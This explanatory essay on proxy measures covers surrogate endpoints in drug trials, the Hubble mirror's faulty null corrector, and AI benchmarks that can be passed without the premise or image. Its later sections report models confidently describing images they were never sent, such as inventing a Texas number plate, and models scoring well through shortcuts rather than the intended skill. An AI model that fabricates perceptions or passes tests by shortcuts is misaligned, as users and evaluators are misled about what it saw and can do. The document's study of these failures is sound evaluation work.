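In the year that CAST stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter definition of a surrogate. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) he requires that a test for "no effect on the marker" also be a valid test for "no effect on the outcome". To meet this requirement, he proposes that once we know a patient's marker history, knowing the treatment should tell us nothing more about the patient's risk:

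λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S is the history of the marker up to that time, and x is the treatment. The marker must also help predict death, meaning that λ(t | S) differs from λ(t).

The reasoning takes two steps. The overall death rate on a treatment is an average over the marker histories of the patients who receive it:

λ(t | x) = E[λ(t | S, x) | x]

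If the criterion holds, the treatment can change this average only by changing the marker histories, so a treatment that does not change the marker cannot change the death rate. Inferring a change in deaths from a change in the marker requires the further assumption that the effects of the marker's changes on average risk do not cancel out.

The made-up drug fails the criterion. A patient with 5 extra beats an hour has a 2.5 per cent risk on placebo and a 10 per cent risk on the drug, so the treatment still affects risk after we know the marker.

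A marker that meets the criterion for one treatment may fail it for another. In Prentice's example, smoking habits might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the cancer directly. Prentice is "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because an intervention in one large trial improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

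The criterion is also hard to check, as Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note, and it is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary. Checking it for a new drug requires data on deaths among people taking that drug, and anyone with enough of that data has little need for a surrogate. A surrogate saves work only if evidence from earlier treatments applies to the new one.

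### Comparing effects across many trials

*Trial-level validation* examines whether it does. Researchers collect trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. For each trial i they estimate the treatment's effect on the marker, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ, and then fit a line:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + eᵢ

If the errors eᵢ are small, the effect of a similar treatment on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome well. Whether patients with better markers live longer is a separate question. Each trial, even one with a thousand patients, supplies only one point on the graph, so validation takes many trials.

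HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. Researchers had hoped to judge treatments by the number of these cells in the blood. Fleming and DeMets report that in 16 major trials, the treatment improved the CD4 count in 7 of the 8 trials where it delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 where it did not.

By the same arithmetic as for the team with its repeated tests, a better CD4 count multiplies the odds that a treatment works by (7/8) / (6/8), or about 1.17. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 54 per cent. Sixteen trials are too few to fix these rates precisely, but a better CD4 count was clearly weak evidence that a treatment worked. The Concorde trial, for example, gave the drug zidovudine to some patients immediately and to others only when symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, yet 95 patients died in that group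 and 76 in the other.

A measure that closely predicted benefit in past trials may not do so for a new drug that works differently. Fleming and DeMets accepted that a fall in blood pressure reliably indicated the benefit of low-dose diuretics, older drugs that make the body shed salt and water. They did not think it safe to assume the same of newer blood-pressure drugs, which might have harmful effects of their own.

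### The cost of waiting for deaths

Surrogates are attractive because trials that count deaths need so many patients. Suppose a drug reduces the yearly death rate from 5 to 3.5 per cent. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level needs about 2,800 patients in each group. If the drug suppresses extra beats in 75 per cent of patients and a placebo does so in 25 per cent, a trial of suppression needs about 12 in each group. If the drug works, each year that 200,000 patients went without it would also mean about 3,000 avoidable deaths.

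Some surrogates have worked. HIV researchers moved from CD4 counts to viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets doubted this marker too, because the new protease inhibitors lowered it only briefly. Doctors then found that drug combinations could keep the virus suppressed, and deaths from AIDS fell steeply. The FDA now grants full approval to HIV drugs based on viral load. This surrogate may work because the virus causes the disease, whereas extra heartbeats may mostly be a sign of a damaged heart.

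Surrogates can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow microbes but cannot kill them. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon gamma that would measure only how well these cells killed bacteria, but before it began they extended it to count serious infections as well. The drug reduced serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria, so the short trial would have led the researchers to discard a good treatment.

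Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which drugs deserve a large trial, and then measuring the outcome itself in that trial. Regulators sometimes approve a drug before its outcome trial is finished, on condition that the manufacturer completes the trial. The FDA did this with flosequinan, a heart-failure drug that improved patients' ability to exercise. The required trial showed that the drug raised the death rate by 43 per cent, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

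An outcome trial can become a proxy if people apply its result too widely. The first CAST report warned that nobody knew whether the findings held for other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied them to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. It accepts the warning against flecainide for patients with a weakened heart after a heart attack, and disputes only extending that warning to these other conditions.

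In 2024 researchers extended CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, to cover surrogate endpoints. Under the extension, trial authors should state that their main endpoint is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and give the evidence that it is valid, which amounts to a validity argument. But they can comply without any such evidence, as long as they say there is none.

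Cancer drugs often still lack evidence that they improve survival or quality of life. The FDA's accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, while trials to confirm its benefit continue. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 such approvals that were more than five years old. Only 20 had led to a confirmed improvement in survival or quality of life, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, partly because it accepted some confirmatory trials that measured another surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew.

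## The Hubble mirror tested with a faulty instrument

The recorders in the heart-drug trial counted extra beats correctly, but the doctors drew the wrong conclusion from the count. A proxy can also fail earlier, when the instrument that measures it is wrong. This happened with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched on 24 April 1990. Hubble should have produced images ten times sharper than the best from the ground, because it orbits above the atmosphere, which blurs them. Two months after the launch, NASA announced that the telescope would not focus properly. It then appointed a board of investigation under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

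The fault lay in the primary mirror, a 2.4-metre glass disc that collects the telescope's light. The Perkin-Elmer Corporation in Connecticut finished polishing it in April 1981. The target problem was to make a mirror of the right shape, and the proxy problem was to make one that matched an optical device called the *reflective null corrector*. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the company planned to rely entirely on this device for precise measurements, both to guide the polishing and to judge the finished mirror, and NASA accepted the plan.

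### What a null corrector does

A spherical mirror is easy to test. Light from the centre of the sphere meets every part of the surface head-on and returns the way it came. An interferometer combines the returning light with a reference beam, which produces light and dark stripes called fringes. A perfect sphere gives straight, evenly spaced fringes, and a bump or hollow bends them. A shift of one whole fringe means the surface is off by half a wavelength, or about 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) with the red laser Perkin-Elmer used.

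But a spherical mirror makes a poor telescope, because light from its edge focuses nearer the mirror than light from its middle, which blurs the image. This is called *spherical aberration*. Hubble's primary mirror had to be a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter towards the edge than a sphere. If an optician tested a perfect hyperboloid as though it were a sphere, the fringes would bend, and any real flaw would be hard to see.

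A null corrector is a set of lenses or small mirrors that reshapes the light on its way to the large mirror, so that the light meets every part of a correct hyperboloid head-on. A mirror of the right shape then gives straight fringes instead of bent ones, and the optician polishes wherever the fringes still bend. If the corrector has an error, the optician polishes the mirror to the wrong shape.

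Perkin-Elmer's device contained two small mirrors and a lens. Engineers could calculate the shape of the template from the dimensions of these parts and the distances between them, which had to be correct to 10 micrometres. This was an advantage over traditional null correctors, which contained only lenses and whose spacings nobody could measure after assembly.

### How the lens came to be in the wrong place

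Perkin-Elmer had built the device for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror and adapted it for Hubble with a new lens and new spacings. The technicians used a metal rod of known length to set the distance between the lens and the lower of the two small mirrors. They placed one end of the rod at the lower mirror's centre of curvature and brought the lens up to the other end. They positioned the rod precisely by focusing a beam of light on its polished tip and watching the reflection.

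The beam had to hit the middle of the rod's tip, so the company fitted a cap over the tip with a small hole in the centre. The top of the cap had a non-reflecting coating, so only the rod should have reflected the light. But some of the coating had broken away beside the hole. The technician apparently focused on this bare patch instead of the rod, and the lens ended up about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, an error 130 times the tolerance.

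There was an immediate sign of trouble when the screws that moved the lens ran out of travel before it reached the position the rod indicated. Someone inserted spacers to make more room, which the NASA board thought should have led to a formal review. The board could not find the records, so it described the broken coating as the most likely cause of the error. When investigators repeated the procedure with the original equipment in 1990, they found the mistake easy to make. The lens was clearly misplaced, since the device had stood unused in its test tower since 1982 and optical and mechanical measurements both found the same error.

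### Why more polishing did not help

Let t be the right shape for the mirror, m its actual shape and e the error in the template. The device measures the difference between the mirror and the template:

m − (t + e)

Polishing reduces this difference towards zero, so m approaches t + e, and the mirror's true error, m − t, approaches e. The reading does not contain e separately, so an optician who follows the reading cannot remove e.

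By the end, the mirror matched the template to better than 0.014 of a wavelength, which was better than the contract required. (This figure and those below are root-mean-square averages of the distortion in the reflected light.) The true error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, or ten times the tolerance. If the remaining polishing flaws were unrelated to the error in the template, the two combine as follows:

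true error = √(reading² + 0.4²)

At a reading of 0.4, the true error would be 0.57. Polishing until the reading fell to 0.1 would reduce the true error to 0.41, so the early work did improve the mirror. Going from 0.1 to 0.014 would cut the reading to a seventh but reduce the true error by only about 3 per cent. At this stage, the company's skilled and patient work went almost entirely into improving the passing test result.

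The physical error in the glass was tiny. Opticians describe how far a surface departs from a sphere by a number called the conic constant. Hubble's should have been −1.0023, and Burrows (1991), in *Hubble Space Telescope optics*, gives the actual value as −1.0139. For a mirror with radius of curvature R, a difference of 0.0116 changes the height of the surface at distance r from the centre by about

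0.0116 × r⁴ / (8R³) = 0.0116 × 1,200⁴ / (8 × 11,040³) ≈ 0.0022 mm

The edge of the mirror was therefore about 2 micrometres too low, a small fraction of the width of a hair. But Hubble spread 70 per cent of a star's light over a circle of radius 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). NASA had specified a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, so the light covered 49 times the intended area. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw threatened as many as half of the planned experiments and observations.

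Because the mirror matched the wrong template precisely, it was smooth and its error was simple enough for other optics to cancel. Burrows found that images from orbit and measurements on the faulty device implied the same shape, so engineers could design the correction with confidence. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993.

### Two tests that showed the error

Perkin-Elmer had evidence of the fault nine years before the launch. An *inverse null corrector* imitated the reflection from a perfect primary mirror. Technicians swung it under the main device at the beginning and end of each test session to check the alignment. The fringes should have been straight, but they were bent every time. No adjustment straightened them, and the staff blamed the inverse null corrector.

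The other evidence came from a *refractive null corrector*, the traditional kind made only of lenses. The company had used it to guide the early, rougher polishing and used it again in May 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. The fringes were bent in this test too, but the procedure needed only those near the centre, so nobody analysed the rest.

| Template | What it tested | Fringes |
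|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | Hubble's mirror | Straight |
| Reflective null corrector | An imitation of a perfect mirror | Bent |
| Refractive null corrector | Hubble's mirror | Bent |

A single fault in the reflective null corrector explains all three rows. If that device was correct, both of the others had to be faulty, and their separate faults had to resemble the same error in the mirror. Someone who saw only one of the bent patterns could reasonably suspect the auxiliary device. The two patterns together made that explanation much less likely, but there is no sign that anyone formally compared them.

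### Why the company trusted the main device

Perkin-Elmer had some reason to trust the reflective null corrector over the inverse null corrector. It needed to measure the mirror to about 0.01 of a wavelength and had concluded that only the reflective null corrector could do so. When two instruments disagree, it usually makes sense to believe the more precise one. The inverse null corrector was also very sensitive to alignment, and the staff suspected that its parts were slightly misplaced. Their distrust was partly justified, since investigators in 1990 found a small error in that instrument's design calculations.

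This rule depends on the more precise instrument being assembled correctly. A jeweller's balance is more accurate than a kitchen scale, but if the balance shows 5 grams and the scale shows 200, the scale's usual error of a gram or two does not explain the difference. The NASA board calculated that the refractive null corrector was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse null corrector to 0.14. Neither was accurate enough to confirm that the mirror met its specification, but both could detect an error of 0.4 of a wavelength, which was about twenty times the uncertainty of the first and three times that of the second. Perkin-Elmer had assumed, without an independent check, that the refractive device was unreliable.

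The company's validity argument for the main device was that if the parts and spacings were correct, the template was correct, and a mirror that matched it had the right shape. The weak point was the lens spacing. The designers meant technicians to be able to remeasure the spacings at any time, but the longer rod for Hubble would not fit into the assembled device, and nobody remeasured them. The staff called the main device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but the board found no definition of these terms and no record of a certification.

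### The test of the whole telescope

A test of the assembled telescope would have avoided null correctors. For full accuracy, it would have needed a flat mirror as large as the primary, and checking that flat mirror in one measurement would have needed a spherical mirror about 15 per cent larger. The board estimated that this would cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly. The engineers believed that if each mirror met its own specification, a test of the whole telescope would be useful only if it was about as accurate as the tests of the individual mirrors, and they could not justify the expense.

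They had again overlooked the difference between confirming a fine tolerance and catching a gross mistake, for which a much cheaper test would have been enough. Perkin-Elmer even shone light through part of the assembled telescope, using an aperture about 0.3 metres wide, but only to check where it focused. The engineers apparently thought this covered too little of the mirror to reveal anything about its shape, and gravity was distorting the telescope as it lay on its side. The board accepts that these problems complicated the data, but thinks a careful analysis might have revealed the error.

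An internal company review in 1981 recommended a second kind of test on the mirror to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector", according to Rodney in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, a companion report on quality assurance. The review also proposed a simple test of the two mirrors together, using a flat mirror only 12 inches across. Rodney found no record of what happened to these proposals. The board says that managers never seriously considered such tests, mainly because they did not think a gross error was realistically possible.

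### Schedule and management

Delays and rising costs made matters worse. The first phase of work on the mirror had taken 86 weeks instead of 50. In 1981 and early 1982, the estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, other parts of the telescope were in trouble, and the programme might be cancelled. After the company finished polishing the mirror, it abandoned a final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money.

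The way the work was organised also kept the contrary readings from people who could have interpreted them. The division that made the mirror worked behind a door with a cipher lock, and the company's managers, with NASA's agreement, kept quality inspectors out of the measuring area. The inspectors who worked elsewhere on the project answered to its manager, who was also responsible for the schedule. The designer of the main device and its inverse had never been up the tower to see the main device in use, according to Rodney. Several technical staff worried that the bent fringes indicated a flaw in the mirror, but their concerns went no further than the head of the division.

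The NASA board blamed NASA as well as Perkin-Elmer. NASA's managers lacked the expertise to supervise the optical work closely, and the NASA centre in charge tended to treat problems raised at reviews as signs of bad management. Board member John Mangus compared this climate to the one before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*. The board acknowledges that its judgements benefit from hindsight, but the 1981 review described the possible fault before anyone knew it existed.

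### A second measurement with different errors

This case supports using a second measurement that does not share the first one's errors. Repeating the test with the reflective null corrector could not help, just as more passes on the old test could not help the team in the earlier probability example. The refractive null corrector was a better check because it had its own lenses and spacings, so the misplaced lens could not affect it. Even a carefully built second device might have had the same fault if it had been set with the same rod and damaged cap.

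Perkin-Elmer used this guard on Hubble's smaller secondary mirror, checking its shape with two independent tests, and the mirror met its specification. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup primary mirror, which Kodak tested with two null correctors of different designs. The board has every reason to believe the backup has the right shape. NASA could have used Kodak's mirror or instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's work, but it treated the two companies as competitors and never made the comparison.

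The second measurement can be much cruder than the first, as long as it is accurate enough to catch an error that would ruin the result. But it helps only if someone acts when the two disagree. Rodney cites independent consultants who concluded that cross-checks would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore", but Perkin-Elmer's staff had seen such discrepancies for months and ignored them.

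A disagreement between two instruments does not show which one is wrong, and people under pressure have a strong motive to blame the one that gave the unwelcome result. Perkin-Elmer's test procedures mostly did not state what result to expect, and nobody had set limits on how much the results from different null correctors could differ. If the company had decided beforehand how large a difference would stop the work, and who outside the division had to be told, the staff could not have dismissed the bent fringes so easily.

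## Benchmarks that can be passed without reading the question or seeing the image

People who use benchmarks for AI systems can delete the part of each question that a system is supposed to need and see whether it still gets the answers right. If it does, a high score alone does not show that the system used that part.

A well-known use of this check is in *natural language inference*, where a program decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral about it. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral about "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true. Many researchers treated success at this task as a sign of language understanding, since the right label depends on what both sentences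 mean.

The largest dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. Its builders used photo captions as premises and paid crowd-workers (people who do small tasks online) to write one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. A second dataset, MultiNLI, takes its premises from more varied sources, such as fiction and telephone calls.

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers that saw only the hypotheses. The label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so these classifiers should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67 per cent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34 per cent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI the figures were about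 53 per cent and 35 per cent.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It scored 69 per cent on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published system, which saw both the premise and the hypothesis, had scored 80.6.

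### The crowd-workers' habits

The classifiers succeeded because workers who write thousands of sentences at speed fall into habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so words such as "no" and "nobody" point to contradiction. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody", and every one was a contradiction. "Sleeping" is another clue, since someone asleep can't be doing whatever the photo shows. "Cat" is also a clue, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

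For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention, which also made these sentences longer. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's guidelines for workers may have encouraged both habits, since the sentences about the two dogs come from those guidelines and contain "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

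Someone checking pairs one at a time would find nothing to correct, because none of these sentences is wrong and the pattern appears only across thousands of them.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading programs that read both sentences scored 92 to 93 per cent on SNLI's easy pairs and 69 to 73 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that the programs rely heavily on the clues, which is plausible, but the easy pairs may also be easier for a program that reads both sentences properly.

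### HANS, a test where the shortcut fails

*Shortcut learning* happens when a system learns a rule that works on the questions it usually gets but does not solve the target problem. For instance, an image-recognition network may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because the guitars in its training photos appeared with humans and never with monkeys.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language programs had learned to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. To check, they built a test on which this shortcut gives wrong answers. The shortcut works when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", although that premise contains the same words.

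Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. Under one, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the other, a premise entails any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

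Four programs trained on MultiNLI were tested on HANS. The strongest was BERT, a language model from Google, which labelled about 84 per cent of ordinary MultiNLI pairs correctly. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, all four were nearly perfect. On the pairs where it fails, BERT averaged about 12 per cent and the others did worse, while random guessing would have scored 50. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every pair wrong.

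The sentences were not too hard for people, since three linguists averaged 97 per cent and crowd-workers 76 per cent. The crowd-workers made errors about equally often on both kinds of pair, whereas the programs' errors were almost all on one kind, as expected if they were using the shortcut. Like the set 1 17 23 in Wason's puzzle, HANS is informative because the rival explanations predict different results.

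Training on MultiNLI did little to correct the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 of its training pairs support the rule and only 261 contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the programs did very well on HANS. But the added pairs could replace one shortcut with another. In one experiment, BERT's extra training included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, but none that did. BERT then misjudged every passive premise that did entail its hypothesis, apparently because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything.

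### Medical questions without the images

The same check works on systems that answer questions about images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two medical benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA. Each question has a short case description, one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photo of a rash, and several possible answers. They ran 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions with and without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Random guessing would score 20 per cent on these.

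| Model | NEJM, with / without images | JAMA, with / without images | 175 image-required questions, with / without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

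The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with the images.

The JAMA scores hardly changed for most models, but this is not necessarily a fault in the benchmark. A doctor can often make a diagnosis from the patient's history, and a model that does so is using medical knowledge. Reporting 86.6 per cent as a measure of how well GPT-5 reads medical images would be a mistake.

High scores without the image are harder to explain on the 175 image-required questions, because their text may be no more than "What is the diagnosis?". Four of the models still scored 34 to 38 per cent without the image. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions. As they replaced more, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7 per cent to 20, the level of guessing. With the image, its score rose from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent, because the new wrong answers were easy to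 rule out. So without the image, the models seem to have relied on the original list of options. Either they had seen the questions in training, or the right answer stands out from the usual wrong ones.

GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, as a careful doctor would, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Its score of 3.4 per cent is therefore not a sign of a better benchmark.

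### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often do not mention that an image is missing. When leading models of late 2025 received 200 questions about images, but no images, they confidently described what they "saw" more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Asked for the number plate in a photo, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. The paper calls this the *mirage* effect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and Haque, 2026) reports rates of 57 to 75 per cent for 14 models on 19,004 samples.

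Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed. They report that the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual scores on average. For three of the benchmarks they give the number of questions that three of the models got right without images, which works out as follows:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, with / without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with / without images | Gemini 3 Pro, with / without images |
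|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 |

These figures are somewhat weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the score without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 per cent without images and gained 37 points with them. But every figure in the table is well above chance.

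*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation of how training can produce such models. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. The paper compares the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image:

loss without the image − loss with the image = β

Here β is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to 95 per cent of questions of the form "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" is yes. The image then adds at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with at most 1 bit if half the answers were yes, so training does little to make the model use the image. Most of these models also start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, so they are good at predicting answers from text before training on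 images begins.

The same paper reports that the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten kinds of question. Readers can infer little about any one benchmark from an average over such different ones.

### How to run the missing-input check

Researchers in language processing call this check a *partial-input baseline*. It takes four steps:

1. State the target problem and identify a part of the input that it requires, such as the premise or the image.
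2. Delete that part from every question and leave everything else as it was, including the instructions.
3. Run the system again on the reduced questions.
4. Compare the result with the full score and with chance, meaning the score from random guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions about images, each with four possible answers. A model gets 320 right with the images (80 per cent) and 220 right without them (55 per cent). Random guessing would get about 100 right and very rarely more than 125, so luck does not explain the 220.

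Some of the 220 are still lucky guesses. If the text gives away the answer to a share k of the questions and the model guesses the rest, then

k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.55

which gives k = 0.4. The text therefore gives away about 160 answers, and the model guesses 60 of the other 240. If it also used the text for those 160 when it had the images, it got only 160 of the remaining 240 right, or 67 per cent. This is a better estimate than 80 per cent of how it does on questions that need the image.

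More generally, the share of questions that the remaining input gives away is

k = (score without the input − chance) / (1 − chance)

For SNLI this is (0.67 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343), or about half of the pairs. For GPT-5 on the 175 medical questions it is 22 per cent.

The wording of the prompt affects how well a model scores without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without telling it. Benchmark builders often ask models to guess in this way to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. It also helps to count refusals separately, since a refusal doesn't show whether the text contains clues.

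In a stronger version of step 3, researchers train a new model on the reduced questions, which can reveal patterns that existing models have not learned. The two groups in 2018 did this, and *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The comparison with radiologists is less striking because the model had practised on so many questions in the same format. But the result does prove that a top score on this benchmark does not require seeing the X-rays.

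### What the check cannot show

A high score without the input shows that the benchmark can be passed that way, but not that a given model does so when it has the input. Later work repeats this point, including *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which credits it to Feng and colleagues. In the made-up benchmark, the model may have looked at every image and ignored the clues in the text. Its explanations can't show whether it did, because models describe missing images as fluently as real ones. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored an image it had been given.

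A more direct test changes the input so that the right answer changes too. HANS does this for pairs of sentences, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses similar tests of whether language models ignore the premise. Gu and colleagues took 40 medical questions and swapped each image for one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. They take this as evidence that models rely on learned associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read.

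The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers. The 83.3 per cent of those answers that were originally right would now be wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7 per cent. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

A low score without the input also does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing each SNLI premise with the name of the right label. Every hypothesis appeared three times, once with each label, so a classifier given only the hypothesis could do no better than chance. A program that was also given the premise could score 100 per cent by copying it.

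A check on the premise alone would expose that trick, so they designed another that needs both the premise and the hypothesis. They put one code letter in each. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Each letter occurs equally often with all three labels, so the label can be predicted from the pair but not from either letter alone.

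They found something similar in the real data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 per cent, so one more word solved 15 per cent of the pairs that had seemed hard. In one of these pairs the word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". Children in photo captions usually smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly answered "contradiction" without knowing what the boy in the caption was doing.

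### What filtering leaves behind

Benchmark builders have taken these findings seriously. Samuel Bowman, who helped build both SNLI and MultiNLI, co-wrote the paper by Gururangan and colleagues, which released the hard pairs as separate test sets. Removing the easy questions altogether is the obvious next step, but it has its own problems.

Removing a clue can create the opposite clue. If builders delete every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a program can learn that the word rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

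Filters also become outdated as models improve. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, used wrong answers that had fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model, soon solved it easily. MMMU-Pro is a version of an older benchmark with the questions that text-only models could answer removed, but the three models in the table above still scored 45 to 50 per cent on it without images.

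Asadi and colleagues propose filtering the questions again for each new comparison. Their method, *B-Clean*, runs every model being compared without images and removes each question that at least one of them gets right. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. On the remaining questions, with the images restored, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0 per cent to 67.1 on MMMU-Pro, where its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared, and from 61.5 per cent to 15.4 on MicroVQA.

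The last figure is below the 20 per cent that random guessing would score, so it can't be a simple measure of what the model sees. B-Clean keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, and in many of these the text probably points to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the text at all will then do worse than one that guesses at random. The method also discards many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues. The B-Clean paper warns that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

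Having language models write the test items instead of crowd-workers has not solved the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the 2018 experiment on hypotheses written by language models, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis again scored well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns of its own.

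Another approach changes the training instead of the benchmark. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to training pairs that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. This raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. But SNLI's test pairs contain the same clues as its training pairs, so a model that stopped using those clues might well score lower on them. A benchmark such as HANS would be a better test of improvement.

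## Code judged by its tests instead of by the people who maintain it

In benchmarks for writing software, automatic tests usually check only whether a change to a program produces the right output. Other people also have to read the change and build on it later, so the grading may not cover everything that matters.

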